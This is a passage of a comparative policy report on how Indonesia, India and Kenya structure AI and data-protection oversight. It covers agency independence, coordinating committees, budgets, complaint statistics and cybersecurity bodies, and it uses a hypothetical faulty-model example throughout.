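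That may be true, and a channel can be harmless, but it matters whether Komdigi may comment on a report or hold it back, and whether the agency's budget also passes through the ministry. PPC Land found no budget line for the agency in the ministry's July announcement. AHP's summary mentions no fixed term for the head and no protection against dismissal. A later president could also rewrite the regulation without parliament, although Law 27 of 2022 would still require some agency.

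The agency's first staff would come from Komdigi's data protection unit, which the draft requires to move there. The agency could then start work at once with people who already know the complaints, and Indonesia would avoid having two offices with the same job. However, these staff would have to investigate former colleagues. If another attack hit a data centre that Komdigi ran, they would have to inspect their old ministry and send their conclusions to the president through it. A fine based on revenue would also have little effect on a government department, so the agency would have to rely on orders and publicity, and would need a head who isn't afraid to use them against a minister.

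On this evidence, the agency would have weak formal independence, less than Nigeria's commission, which has its own statute. This need not be permanent, since Brazil's data protection authority also began under the executive.

### AI rules without penalties

Komdigi wants to base AI governance on ethics and personal data protection, and it has drafted a presidential regulation for each in parallel. The AI regulation, a national roadmap, has been delayed at least as often as the data regulation. According to *AI rules pushed to 2026 as Indonesian government charts next move* (Juwita, 2025), the roadmap's target date moved from mid-2025 to October 2025 and then to early 2026. The ministry was still finalising it in July 2026, and in October *Indonesia Siapkan Aturan Etika AI dan Peta Jalan Nasional* (Wicaksono, 2026) reported that the government was still preparing the ethics rules and the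 roadmap. Until they appear, the main national text on AI is an ethics guideline from 2023.

The roadmap would sort AI products into low, medium and high risk and regulate the riskiest most fully. In its July announcement, the ministry did not say who would classify a product or what duties each class would carry. Meutya has said that ministries and agencies would write their own AI rules after the roadmap comes out, and that the sectors would handle detailed enforcement. This looks like Malaysia's system of sector leads without its central body, because the published accounts mention nobody who could reject a weak code. She advised government institutions not to use AI until they had internal rules. Her advice was not binding, and the government was then planning its own AI projects, including a tool to monitor its free school meals programme.

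The roadmap can carry no penalties because, under Indonesian law, a presidential regulation cannot create them; only a law passed by parliament can. Government Regulation 33 can set out fines because it implements Law 27 of 2022, which authorises them, but there is no AI law for the roadmap to implement. Heru Sutadi, who heads the Indonesian ICT Institute, told Juwita that penalties for misusing AI can come only from existing laws, such as those on data protection and electronic transactions. He warned that gaps in the data protection rules could delay AI enforcement too.

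In the surname example, if the roadmap classed the bank's lending model as high risk and the bank ignored its duties, the roadmap itself would provide no penalty. The bank's misuse of personal details might break Law 27 of 2022, but only the data protection agency could fine it or suspend the processing. Without that agency, the customer could still sue, the police could look for a crime, or the financial regulator could act under its own rules. The tax office has no equivalent outside regulator, so the people it wrongly audited would have the fewest options.

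Even a working data agency would leave some AI risks uncovered, such as an AI agent that breaks into a power company without touching personal data. Komdigi is working with BSSN on rules for attacks by AI agents, according to CNN Indonesia's *Antisipasi Serangan Agen AI, Komdigi Siapkan Regulasi* (2026). If these rules are also ministerial or presidential regulations, they will have the same limit on penalties, and BSSN will again depend on other institutions to follow its advice.

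Parliament may supply the missing statute. On 17 November 2026 its Commission I, which oversees communications, proposed an AI bill for the 2027 legislative programme, partly to catch up with neighbouring countries (Putra, 2026, *Komisi I DPR Usulkan RUU Kecerdasan Artifisial Masuk Prolegnas 2027*). A place on the programme does not guarantee passage. If lawmakers take up the bill, they could use it to set penalties for AI misuse. They could also name the enforcing body and set a deadline for it to open, which they did not do in 2022.

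## India: an inter-ministerial group

On 13 April 2026 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) set up the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG), a committee to align the work of ministries, departments and regulators on AI policy. The group is close to a pure task force, but MeitY also acts as a coordinating ministry because it chairs and convenes the group. There is little public record of the group's first eight months. Cybersecurity provides a longer record of the same method, because India has split that work among several bodies for about two decades.

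### Ten seats

MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), a short office memorandum, created the group and lists its ten members by office. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, chairs it, the junior IT minister is vice-chair, and MeitY's most senior civil servant is the convener. The departments of telecommunications, economic affairs, and science and technology each send their top official. The other four members are the government's principal scientific adviser, its chief economic adviser, the head of the state policy institute NITI Aayog, and a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat, which serves the prime minister's security council.

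MeitY therefore holds three of the ten seats, and only three other departments have one. The health, home, labour and foreign ministries have none, and neither does any regulator. Nadkarni's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* lists the telecoms, competition, data protection, banking and securities regulators among those left out. If a model update caused a hospital and a bank to confuse people who share a surname, no member of the group would be responsible for the hospital or supervise the bank. The finance ministry's seat belongs to its economic affairs department, but a different department runs the tax office.

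On the same day, MeitY set up an advisory body for the group, the Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC). According to MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026), it briefs the group on new AI capabilities, risks, gaps in regulation and foreign policy developments. MeitY's top official chairs it, and two members are professors at the Indian Institutes of Technology. The other three members represent industry bodies: NASSCOM, which represents software companies; the Data Security Council of India, which NASSCOM founded; and a hardware manufacturers' association. These bodies know the products well, but they represent companies that would have to comply with any new rules, and they hold half the seats on a committee that looks for gaps in regulation. No member comes from a consumer group, a trade union or a hospital.

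### What the group can compel

The group cannot compel a ministry or regulator to do anything. Its memorandum cites no statute and rests on the IT minister's approval, so a later minister could reshape or end the group with another memorandum. The memorandum also provides no budget or staff and doesn't require the group to meet at any particular interval.

Most of the group's nine terms of reference involve coordinating, studying or planning. The closest thing to a power is the task of issuing guidelines so that firms are "held accountable for compliance with local laws". A bank that ignored such a guideline would not break the law unless the bank's regulator had adopted the guideline.

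The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, might decline to pass on reports of borrowers whom a faulty model had turned away. The group could invite the bank's governor to a meeting, but the bank has its own statutes and could refuse. The central government can legally give the bank directions in the public interest, but that power belongs to the government as a whole, and governments have been very reluctant to use it. If the health minister refused to share hospital reports, Vaishnaw could not overrule a cabinet colleague of the same rank, and the dispute would have to go to the cabinet or the prime minister. Malaysia's prime minister chairs its cybersecurity committee, so that committee can settle such a dispute itself.

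The group's decisions can still become legally binding if a member already has the power to act on them. MeitY writes the rules for online platforms under the Information Technology Act 2000. Rules that took effect in February 2026 require platforms to detect, label and restrict harmful AI-generated content, as Nadkarni explains. If the group agreed on a stricter label for deepfakes, Vaishnaw could write it into those rules. He has no comparable power over lending models or hospital tools, so the group is likely to be most effective on subjects MeitY already controls.

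### From the guidelines to a mandate on jobs

The group comes from the AI Governance Guidelines, which MeitY published in November 2025 and promoted again at an international AI summit in Delhi in February 2026. According to the Press Information Bureau's summary, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), the drafting committee thought that existing laws could address many AI risks, and that the government should review them for gaps and amend them where necessary. One of its seven principles puts responsible innovation ahead of "cautionary restraint", all else being equal. The drafting committee also recommended an AI Governance Group, the expert committee and adequate resources for the IndiaAI Safety Institute.

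The government announced the AI Safety Institute in January 2025 as a network of universities and research bodies. Under the guidelines, it would do research, draft standards, develop tests and benchmarks, work with foreign counterparts, and advise regulators and industry. It could show a health regulator that has inspectors but no machine-learning engineers how to test a hospital's model, but the guidelines give it no power to demand the model from its developer or take it off the market. It also has no seat of its own on the AIGEG or the expert committee, which is odd because it is supposed to have the most expertise in testing.

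The guidelines also propose a national AI incident database, which the action plan schedules for launch in the medium term. Reporting would be "federated", with incidents recorded locally and fed into a national system. Depending on how officials build it, the database could show that AI systems at a bank and a hospital had the same fault. The AIGEG's terms of reference mention neither incident reports nor testing, so the memorandum does not make the group responsible for either.

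They do give it work that the guidelines' summary did not assign to the proposed group. The Economic Survey, the finance ministry's annual review, had called for a body that would fit AI deployment to labour conditions and social stability. Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy*, on a government-run information site, explains that the new group carries out both sets of recommendations. The word "Economic" entered its name, and three of its nine tasks now concern jobs:

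- With industry and others, it must draw up a ten-year roadmap for AI deployment, covering which occupations and regions AI will affect and how far it will replace or assist workers.
- It must assess effects on the labour market in advance and prepare transition plans that take account of informal work, differences in skill and regional variation.
- It must sort uses of AI into categories such as "deploy", "pilot" and "defer".

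The last task classifies systems by data availability, skills, legal frameworks and the capacity for labour adjustment. Although it resembles a risk classification, its criteria do not include how badly a system could hurt someone. A hospital's record-summarising tool with excellent data and well-trained users could go straight into "deploy" if it threatened few jobs and broke no law, but an update could still make it show a doctor the wrong patient's allergies.

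It makes sense to consider jobs and safety together, because a government that learns about an AI product only after it has displaced workers will be under pressure to ban it, whether or not it is dangerous. But the labour ministry has no seat on the group. Business Standard's *Labour Minister Mandaviya calls for continuous reskilling amid AI boom* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the labour minister, Mansukh Mandaviya, separately called for continuous reskilling and for dialogue between employers and workers. Forecasting employment across India for ten years would also strain a large institute. Giving the task to a committee with no staff of its own looks like the premature load bearing that Pritchett and colleagues warned about.

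### Eight months with little public output

The government promised on its IndiaAI website that the group would speed up coordination (*Government of India constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group*). Two weeks after the launch, officials told the journalist Aashish Aryan that they expected the group to push for one legal framework for all AI companies operating in India (Aryan, 2026, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*). They also expected it to direct most AI funding to a few uses in health care, farming and education, with measurable results within 12 to 18 months. The legal framework would go further than the guidelines, which favored building on existing laws.

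No report of a meeting, guideline or decision by the group had become public by early December 2026. The group may well have met in private, since Indian government committees often don't publish their minutes. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it is working privately or inactive, and a ministry that resisted it would face no public consequences.

The work that became public went through the ministry. On 8 October Vaishnaw announced that a consultation paper on AI regulation, focused on safety, would appear within a month. The subject is within the remit of the group, which he chairs, but he spoke of asking "the department" to write the paper (Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026)). Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reports that the paper had still not appeared on 6 December,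 when MeitY gave those developments as the reason. A month's delay is minor, and the explanation is plausible given how fast models improved that year, but the delay does suggest that the coordinating group has not yet made the government quicker.

An older Indian committee on AI has also stalled. The commerce ministry's panel on AI and copyright finished its first working paper in December 2025 and promised a second within two months. By October 2026 the second had not been written and the panel had fallen silent, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). Officials who serve on committees alongside their main jobs face few consequences for missing a deadline.

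Under its terms, the AIGEG is responsible for developing and overseeing India's foreign policy position on AI governance. In July 2026, however, a junior foreign minister led India's delegation to the first United Nations dialogue on the subject, in Geneva, according to ANI's *India at UN's First AI Governance Dialogue* (2026). The foreign ministry normally leads such delegations and may have consulted the group beforehand, but it has no seat on the group and so no routine occasion to consult it.

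### How India divides cybersecurity

The guidelines assume that the group will work with existing bodies. Several of these deal with cyberattacks, and each of those has a different parent organization.

| Body | Where it sits | Main job | What it can require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In) | MeitY | Collects incident reports, issues warnings and helps victims recover | Information from companies and public bodies, and compliance with its directions |
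| National Critical Information Infrastructure Protection Centre | A technical intelligence agency under the prime minister's office | Protects the most important networks, such as power and banking | Information and protective measures from critical operators |
| Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre | Home ministry | Runs the public cybercrime portal and supports the police | Removal of unlawful material, through notices to online platforms |
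| National Cyber Security Coordinator | National Security Council Secretariat | Coordinates the others and advises on strategy | Nothing from companies |
| Department of Telecommunications | Communications ministry | Secures telecoms networks | Security measures from telecoms companies |

The Information Technology Act provides the legal basis for the first two bodies, so India's cybersecurity system has much more legal power than the AIGEG, although the coordinator at the system's centre has little. In April 2022 CERT-In used its power to require companies, data centres and government organisations to report incidents within six hours of noticing them. Failure to comply can bring up to a year in prison, a fine or both. Parliament had already given CERT-In the authority to set this deadline, so no minister had to persuade the others to accept it.

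CERT-In counted about 1.4 million incidents in 2022 and about 2 million in 2024. These totals include events such as hostile network scans and computers running vulnerable services, so they are not comparable with the few hundred significant incidents that Chile records each year. A team that receives this many reports must sort them automatically, and a team running an AI incident database with a similarly loose definition would have to do the same.

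The bodies do cooperate on shared analysis. In July 2026, for example, CERT-In and the financial sector's response team published a threat report for banks and insurers with MeitY and the security company SISA, according to Digital India's *Archive Press Releases*. Such reports are relatively easy to agree on because they don't change any body's powers.

The government created the coordinator's post in the mid-2010s, but the Allocation of Business Rules did not make anyone responsible for cybersecurity as a whole. The president uses these rules to divide work among ministries under the constitution. On 27 September 2024 the government amended them to give the National Security Council Secretariat "overall coordination and strategic direction for cyber security". The amendment put the security of telecoms networks under the telecommunications department and cybercrime under the home ministry.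 MeitY kept its duties under the Information Technology Act and the job of supporting other ministries.

The change made it harder for two ministries to claim the same job or both deny responsibility for it. But CERT-In remains in MeitY and the secretariat still cannot impose fines, so the coordinator has to rely on the powers of other bodies. Closeness to the prime minister probably matters more in practice than the wording of the rules.

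AI coordination has no such entry. An amendment naming a coordinator for AI would cost almost nothing, and a single minister could not revoke it, whereas he could revoke the AIGEG's memorandum. Other ministries would also have less reason to treat the group as MeitY's own project.

### Two weeks on paper at AIIMS

On 23 November 2022, ransomware hit the All India Institute of Medical Sciences (AIIMS) in Delhi, the country's best-known public hospital. Staff went back to pen and paper for registration, billing and laboratory reports. The police opened a case for extortion and cyberterrorism. CERT-In examined the servers, and the government's computing service helped with the recovery. Central investigators and the home ministry's cybercrime centre also took part. The hospital restored its patient database within about a week and resumed online registration after about two.

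The junior IT minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, told parliament that December that the attackers had encrypted about 1.3 terabytes of data on five servers. The hospital ran its own systems and had divided its network poorly, which let the attackers reach critical applications. CERT-In then sent security advice for the whole health sector through the health ministry.

India's divided system responded fairly well. Several agencies with different skills arrived quickly, and none seems to have refused to help. But AIIMS is where politicians go for treatment, and a district hospital might not have attracted half a dozen agencies in the same week.

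Prevention was the weak point, as it was in Indonesia's data centre attack. Each body in the table could have had some interest in a large hospital's network, yet nobody made AIIMS fix its network before the attack. No penalty for the hospital is publicly known. The same could happen with a shared AI model. An emergency meeting can gather experts after patients are harmed, but making a hospital test each update in advance takes an authority with inspectors and the power to give orders.

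### Fast, cheap and easy to ignore

The best argument for the AIGEG is how quickly the government could set it up. It formally began work about five months after the guidelines proposed it, while Chile took ten years to build its cybersecurity agency and Indonesia has waited four years for a data protection body. The government did not have to draft a bill or move staff between ministries. It can also learn which powers it lacks before asking parliament for them, which is better than setting an agency's design in law while AI is changing this quickly.

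An inter-ministerial group can in principle include every ministry, and MeitY could add the health ministry and the Reserve Bank by amending one page. It hasn't done so, perhaps to keep the group small enough to reach decisions. The group can probably hold a real discussion with ten members, but with forty it would struggle to agree on anything beyond a statement of principles, even though it would be more representative. Inviting regulators only when their industry is on the agenda would be a reasonable compromise.

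The first objection to the model is its lack of powers. This matters little while members agree, but it would be a serious problem if a ministry refused to switch off a popular system or a foreign developer refused to hand over its records.

The group also depends heavily on its chair. Evaluations of national AIDS commissions have described a similar dependence on political patrons. Vaishnaw runs the railways and information and broadcasting ministries as well as MeitY, which gives him influence but leaves him very little time. If the next IT minister has other interests, the group could stop meeting without anyone formally abolishing it. MeitY also funds AI computing and wants more companies to use AI, so it has the same conflict of interest as Nigeria's technology agency. The group's other members could in theory correct this bias, but none of them is responsible for protecting patients,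 borrowers or workers.

Parliament can apply some outside pressure. Its information technology committee plans to review AI safety and cybersecurity among 17 subjects in 2026–27, according to Rediff's *Parliamentary Panel To Tackle Social Media, AI, Cybersecurity* (2026). Members could ask for the group's meeting dates and a list of its decisions, which would show whether it is active.

### The Data Protection Board

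India's oversight body for personal data, the Data Protection Board, has far more legal power than the AIGEG. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 created the Board and lets it investigate breaches and complaints, order remedies and impose penalties of up to 2.5 billion rupees (about $28 million at late-2025 rates). Companies can appeal to a tribunal.

The Board's independence is much weaker than its powers. The Act describes the Board as independent, but the central government appoints the chair and members for two-year terms and can reappoint them. A member who hopes for a second term has a reason to avoid embarrassing a ministry. The government can also exempt state bodies from the Act on grounds such as security and public order. The Board can open a case only after a breach report, a complaint, a government reference or a court direction.

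| | AIGEG | Data Protection Board |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Memorandum that the IT minister approved | Act of parliament |
| Members | Ministers, officials and government advisers | People whom the government appoints for two years |
| Power over companies | None of its own | Orders and large penalties |
| Subject | All AI policy, including jobs | Personal data |
| What could end it | Another memorandum | A new law |

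In the surname example, the Board could act against the bank because the Act requires an organisation to keep personal data accurate and complete when it is likely to use the data for a decision that affects someone, such as a loan refusal. But the borrower would first have to suspect that the bank had mixed up two people's details, and then complain. Like other data protection authorities, the Board could do little about AI harms that involve no personal data. The AIGEG may discuss any AI risk but cannot issue orders.

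The two bodies could make up for some of each other's weaknesses if the Board had a seat on the group. The Board could report a pattern of similar complaints from banks and hospitals, and the group could ask the AI Safety Institute to look for a common fault in the model. But the Board has no enforcement record yet, because MeitY's November 2025 rules gave organisations 18 months before most of their duties began. Once those duties apply, a hospital that suffered an attack like the one on AIIMS would have to send the Board a detailed account within 72 hours, as well as the report CERT-In already requires.

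## Kenya: an independent data commissioner and a proposed AI commissioner

Kenya's *Data Protection Act* (2019) limits the Data Commissioner to a single six-year term, whereas members of India's Data Protection Board can be reappointed. The first commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, served her full term, which spanned a change of president and ended in November 2026. Her Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC) is closer to the independent regulator model than its counterparts in Nigeria, India or Indonesia, although its money still passes through a ministry. A bill in the Senate would create an AI commissioner on much the same pattern.

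### How a commissioner gets and keeps the job

The Act makes the ODPC a state office, a category of public post whose holders must meet the constitution's integrity rules. To fill a vacancy, the Public Service Commission advertises the post, interviews a shortlist and sends the president three names in order of merit. The president nominates one, and the National Assembly must approve the choice.

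Kenya used this procedure in 2026 to replace Kassait. The commission had opened its search by late August, allAfrica reported. It received 152 applications and interviewed 13 people on 5 October. President William Ruto then nominated Lydia Chelagat Sitienei, legal director of the Communications Authority, which regulates telecoms and broadcasting (allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026)). Parliament had approved her by 2 December, according to Capital FM's *Kenya* (2026), about two weeks after Kassait's term ended.

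The rules on dismissal are weaker. Anyone can ask the Public Service Commission to remove the commissioner, on grounds that include incompetence, misconduct and bankruptcy. The commission investigates and hears the commissioner's defence, but then sends its recommendation to the Cabinet Secretary for ICT, Kenya's technology minister. The ICT ministry also runs systems that hold large amounts of personal data, so the commissioner may have investigated the minister who receives the recommendation.

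The constitution gives much stronger protection to a list of commissions and independent offices that includes the Auditor-General but not the ODPC. Parliament must give each of them its own vote in the budget, and the president cannot dismiss the head of one without a tribunal hearing.

### What passes through the ministry and the Treasury

In its accounts for the year to June 2025, which the *Report of the Auditor-General on Office of the Data Protection Commissioner* reproduces, the ODPC describes itself as an "Independent State Office under the Ministry of ICT".

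- **Money.** The Treasury pays the government's share through the State Department for ICT, in monthly instalments. The first arrived on 14 August 2024, six weeks into the financial year, and the last on the year's final day. The office complained that late releases had delayed its work.
- **Staff.** The commissioner appoints them in consultation with the Public Service Commission, which also approved the latest staff structure. Another commission advises on pay. The Treasury has to approve the office's rules for car loans and mortgages.
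- **Organisation.** The commissioner must consult the ICT minister before creating a directorate.
- **Strategy.** The ICT minister of the day wrote the foreword to ODPC's *Strategic Plan FY 2022/3* (2021), and Kassait wrote in its preface that success would depend partly on the minister's "strategic policy guidance". A later minister, William Kabogo, launched the second plan, according to ODPC's *CS William Kabogo Officially Launches Nyeri Regional Office and Strategic Plan 2025-2029*.

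None of this lets a minister decide a case, and the Act requires the commissioner to act independently. But a minister who dislikes a ruling could put pressure on the office by delaying its funding or withholding political support. *Kenya's Plan to Tighten Data Protection Compliance Unveiled in ODPC's 2025–2029 Strategy* (Gichana, 2025) lists political interference and low public trust in the office's independence among the problems the office faces. The office's 2024/25 accounts include promoting its independence among its future tasks.

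### A year's money and staff

The ODPC had a budget of 860.3 million shillings for 2024/25, or about 6.7 million dollars. This is nearly 50 percent more than the 2026 budget of Chile's cybersecurity agency. The government provided 810.3 million shillings, down from 857 million the year before, and 50 million came from registration fees and penalties.

In cash, the office spent 866 million shillings, including about 98 million on furniture, equipment and software. Its expenses were 822 million by the accrual method, which spreads the cost of such purchases over several years. Salaries and other staff costs took 205 million. The office spent 149 million on advertising, printing and public awareness, and recorded 89 million for investigations, enforcement and inspections, not counting salaries. Awareness spending had fallen from 238 million a year earlier, while spending on compliance and inspection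 had more than doubled to 47 million.

The accounts give no staff total, but the auditor found two employees with disabilities and put them at approximately 2% of the workforce, which implies a staff of about 100. In 2021 the office had 12 people and wanted 222, according to the Kenyan outlet Vellum. It has grown quickly since then but still has fewer than half the staff it wanted.

The Auditor-General gave the ODPC's accounts a clean opinion but found two breaches of the law. The ODPC had missed the 5% quota for employees with disabilities, and it had no unit to coordinate climate action. In an appendix, the ODPC maintains that a committee whose work includes planting trees serves as its climate unit. Neither breach concerns how well it protects personal data. The auditor gave no assurance on the performance figures printed beside the accounts, so the complaint and penalty figures are the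 ODPC's own.

In 2022 the office forecast a funding gap of 76%. According to Vellum, its first strategic plan needed 3.6 billion shillings over three years. If the forecast referred to that sum, the office expected to receive less than 900 million. The government transferred nearly 1.7 billion in the last two years alone, so the actual gap was at most about half. The office may have overstated its shortfall, or the Treasury may have provided more than the office expected.

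The second plan, for 2025 to 2029, would cost 12.64 billion shillings. Gichana reports that the office expects to fall short by 3.675 billion, or 29%. This looks optimistic, because raising the other 71% would take about 1.8 billion a year, twice the 2024/25 budget. Kassait did not seem to expect such an increase. She told Kenya News Agency (2025) that the "resource envelope is becoming narrower" and that the office would look for partnerships and project funding.

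In 2024/25, donors not identified in the accounts gave 6.1 million shillings for a data privacy conference. The sum was small, but a regulator that needs billions from partners will probably have to seek money from organisations it also inspects, as Nigeria's commission did when it settled with Meta.

### Nine thousand complaints

The ODPC received 6,817 complaints in roughly its first five years and resolved 6,516 of them, or 96%, according to Gichana. By late January 2026 it had received 9,061, according to Kassait, as reported in allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026).

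| | Year to June 2025 | All years to January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints received | 2,071 | 9,061 |
| Complaints resolved | 1,988 | Not given |
| Determinations (formal decisions on a complaint) | 101 | 357 |
| Enforcement notices | 53 | 134 |
| Penalty notices | 7 | 20 |
| Compensation orders | Not given | 184 |
| Settlements through mediation and similar methods | Not given | 84 |

The table suggests that few complainants get an answer on whether an organisation broke the law, despite the office's 96% resolution rate. In 2024/25 the office issued one determination for every 20 complaints it resolved. Since it was created, determinations and settlements together have accounted for about 5% of the complaints it has received.

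Kassait gave part of the explanation in an interview that allAfrica carried as she left office. Staff check whether a complaint falls within the office's mandate before investigating it. "Resolved" therefore probably includes complaints that staff rejected, complaints that people withdrew, and complaints that the organisation concerned put right after a letter. A quick rejection can be correct, but the published totals do not separate rejections from remedies, and the difference matters to complainants.

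The office has issued about one compensation order for every two determinations, so complainants often benefit when it does reach a formal decision. In Indonesia, by contrast, victims have to sue for compensation without a regulator's help.

Some of the office's numbers conflict. The 2024/25 report lists 53 enforcement notices and seven penalty notices in one place, but 16 enforcement notices and 20 penalty notices in another. Seven penalty notices looks right for the year, because Kassait gave 20 as the total for all years up to January 2026. The report also contains both a count of 89 litigation matters and a statement that no court case involved the office. An AI regulator that expects Parliament to judge it on its caseload should define its categories before it starts counting cases.

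The office collected only 754,454 shillings (less than 6,000 dollars) in fines and penalties in 2024/25, according to its accounts. The maximum fine is 5 million shillings (about 39,000 dollars) and, unlike Nigeria's, does not rise with the size of the company. Some organisations may have appealed or paid late, but even fines paid promptly and in full would be a minor expense for a foreign AI developer.

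### Companies and the state

In 2024/25 the ODPC audited 31 public bodies and 15 private ones. It had planned to audit 20 private organisations and said it fell short because some could not afford the accredited auditors who do the work. Charging companies for audits saves public money, but it lets a company avoid an audit by saying it cannot afford one. The office also published a guidance note for the public sector that year.

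The office's enforcement record does not show the same attention to the state. The published totals for determinations, compensation and penalties do not separate public bodies from companies, and the best-known fines have gone to private organisations. In September 2023 the office fined a digital lender for misusing people's contact details, a nightclub for posting a customer's picture, and a school for posting pictures of pupils without their parents' consent.

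The High Court made the hardest decision against the government, ruling in October 2021 that the state had rolled out its new Huduma identity cards unlawfully because it had not first assessed the risks to people's data. The lead respondent, ICT minister Joe Mucheru, wrote the foreword to the ODPC's strategic plan that same month. Kassait had been in office for less than a year, so it would be harsh to blame her for leaving the case to the judges. Still, a list of the orders that the ODPC has issued to ministries would help show whether an AI regulator could stop the tax office from using a faulty model.

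Large organisations did not always take the ODPC seriously at first. Kassait recalled that some answered its early letters by asking, "Who are you?" She thought they had since become more accountable. She also thought talks with foreign technology companies were lopsided, because Kenya depends on their infrastructure. The Act covers foreign companies that process the data of people in Kenya, but that does not give Kenya equal bargaining power.

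### The cybercrime committee

For cybersecurity, Kenya chose a task force with a statute. The Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act of 2018 set up the National Computer and Cybercrimes Coordination Committee, known as NC4. The interior ministry's top official for internal security chairs it. The other members are:

- the top official for ICT, the Attorney-General and the Director of Public Prosecutions;
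- the heads of the armed forces, the police and the intelligence service;
- the governor of the central bank and the head of the Communications Authority;
- the committee's own director, who runs its secretariat.

Two regulators therefore have permanent seats on the committee, whereas India's AI group has no permanent seats for regulators. The Data Commissioner is not on the 2018 list because the post did not exist yet. A stolen hospital database would concern both NC4 and the ODPC, and they would have to arrange their cooperation outside the committee.

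NC4 advises the government, coordinates the security services on cybercrime and writes security standards for critical infrastructure. Its director can designate systems as critical. Anyone who runs a computer network must report an attack to the committee within 24 hours or risk a fine of up to 200,000 shillings (about 1,500 dollars), two years in prison or both. Like Malaysia's law, this combines a small fine with a severe prison term. In October 2025 Ruto signed an amendment that also lets the committee order the blocking of websites and apps that promote unlawful activity, terrorism or extremist cults, so unlike most task forces, it can give orders to outsiders.

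The committee reports to the National Security Council, which the president chairs, so disputes between committee members can reach someone with the authority to settle them. The Communications Authority, which hosts the national incident response team, publishes quarterly counts of cyber threats that run into the billions because they include automated attempts. The public can learn little from these counts about how the committee handled any particular attack.

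The clearest public test came in July 2023, when attackers flooded eCitizen, the portal for thousands of government services, with traffic. Kenyans lost access to visa, passport and licence applications. The ICT minister, Eliud Owalo, confirmed the attack and said no data had been lost. How far NC4 directed the response is not publicly known. The ODPC now collects its registration fees through eCitizen, so an outage would also interrupt the regulator's income.

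NC4 would be poorly suited to overseeing AI safety as a whole. A committee of security chiefs could respond quickly if criminals used an AI agent to attack the power grid. But patients and borrowers harmed by a faulty model have no obvious way to approach the committee, and its members have little reason to publish what they learn.

### What the AI Bill would create

Senator Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill appeared on 19 February 2026 and had its first reading on 2 April. The Senate's *Bill Digest* (Parliament of Kenya, 2026) describes an Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner that closely resembles the ODPC. Most of the differences make the new office weaker.

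| | Data Commissioner | Proposed AI Commissioner |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Three names from the Public Service Commission; the president nominates; the National Assembly approves | The same, with the approval of Parliament |
| Term | Six years, once | Five years, renewable once |
| Dismissal | The Public Service Commission investigates and makes a recommendation to the ICT minister | The president dismisses on a minister's recommendation |
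| Subject | Personal data | AI systems, whether or not they use personal data |
| Maximum fine for an organisation | 5 million shillings | 5 million shillings, on conviction |

The renewable term is a mistake, because it brings in the weakness of India's Board, which Kenya's own Data Protection Act had avoided.

The AI Commissioner could inspect premises, systems and records, demand information from AI providers, summon witnesses, and issue enforcement notices or fines. The office would audit systems, monitor them after release, investigate complaints, run a sandbox and keep a public register of high-risk systems, including those that county governments use. It would also have to promote AI literacy and equitable access to AI. These promotional duties are milder than the growth targets of Nigeria's technology agency, but they would compete with inspections for money, as the ODPC's awareness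 campaigns appear to have done.

The Bill would classify AI systems as unacceptable, high, limited or minimal risk. The high-risk class covers systems in critical sectors, including health care, finance and public administration. In the surname example, the hospital, the bank and the tax office would therefore face the same duties, whereas Malaysia's proposal could treat them differently. Each would have to assess the risks and the effects on human rights before using the model, keep records of its data, and make its decisions explainable. Public bodies would also have to comply, and it would be an offence to use AI unlawfully in the public sector to the detriment of people's rights.

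The digest lists no duty to report incidents, so the AI Commissioner might learn about the faulty update only from a complaint or an audit. The listed powers do not expressly include suspending a system, though an enforcement notice might have the same effect. As with the ODPC, the minister could not decide a case but could affect many of the conditions for bringing one. The Cabinet Secretary would make the regulations on classification criteria, investigations and appeals, and would receive the office's budget estimates before the National Assembly did.

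The AI Commissioner would chair an advisory committee that meets at least four times a year. The ICT ministry, the ODPC and the national science commission would each send a representative. The other members would be two experts in AI ethics and human rights, nominees of the county governors and one person from civil society. The Communications Authority, the central bank, the health ministry and NC4 would have no seats. The committee could advise on rules and emerging risks but could not resolve disputes between regulators.

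### A third digital regulator, or a bigger second one

A hospital that uses AI on patients' records over a mobile network already has to deal with the ODPC, and the Communications Authority supervises its network provider. The Bill would add a third authority. It also requires high-risk systems to comply with the Data Protection Act, so both commissioners could pursue a single mistake with patients' data. The digest names nobody to decide between them and mentions no rule like Chile's against double penalties.

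CIPIT, a technology law research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, asks whether an existing body such as the ODPC could take on the proposed AI commissioner's role. It also objects to the timing of Nyamu's Bill, which appeared before the government had finished the national AI policy it began work on in November 2025. CIPIT argues that without the policy, the Bill lacks a foundation and its risk classes lack clear criteria based on how Kenyans use AI.

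The practical case against a separate office is stronger than the legal one. The ODPC needed several years and hundreds of millions of shillings a year to reach about 100 staff, and it reports difficulty keeping them because companies want the same experts. A second office would recruit from the same small pool and depend on the same Treasury, which has been releasing the ODPC's money late. Pritchett and colleagues' warning about overloading young organisations applies to the ODPC, but even more to an office with no staff.

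The ODPC can investigate the surname error, and unlike India's Board it can do so on its own initiative. But like the other data protection authorities, it has little power over AI harms that involve no personal data, which is a good argument for a specialist.

The ODPC receives about 2,000 complaints a year, many of which have nothing to do with AI. If it took on model testing, that work would also compete for attention and money with complaints about banks or employers. The senior managers profiled in the 2024/25 accounts include lawyers and certified information systems auditors, but none of the profiles mentions training in AI. The office has issued guidance on AI and lists the lack of a legal framework for AI among its main risks.

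An AI directorate inside the ODPC looks like the better start for Kenya. It could use the existing complaints system, regional offices and audit programme while a small technical team learned to test models. Parliament would need to extend the ODPC's powers to AI harms that involve no personal data, give the directorate its own budget line so that complaint handling did not use up its funds, and require incident reports. A privacy regulator may neglect unfamiliar dangers, but if that happened, Parliament could still move the directorate and its experienced staff into a separate office.

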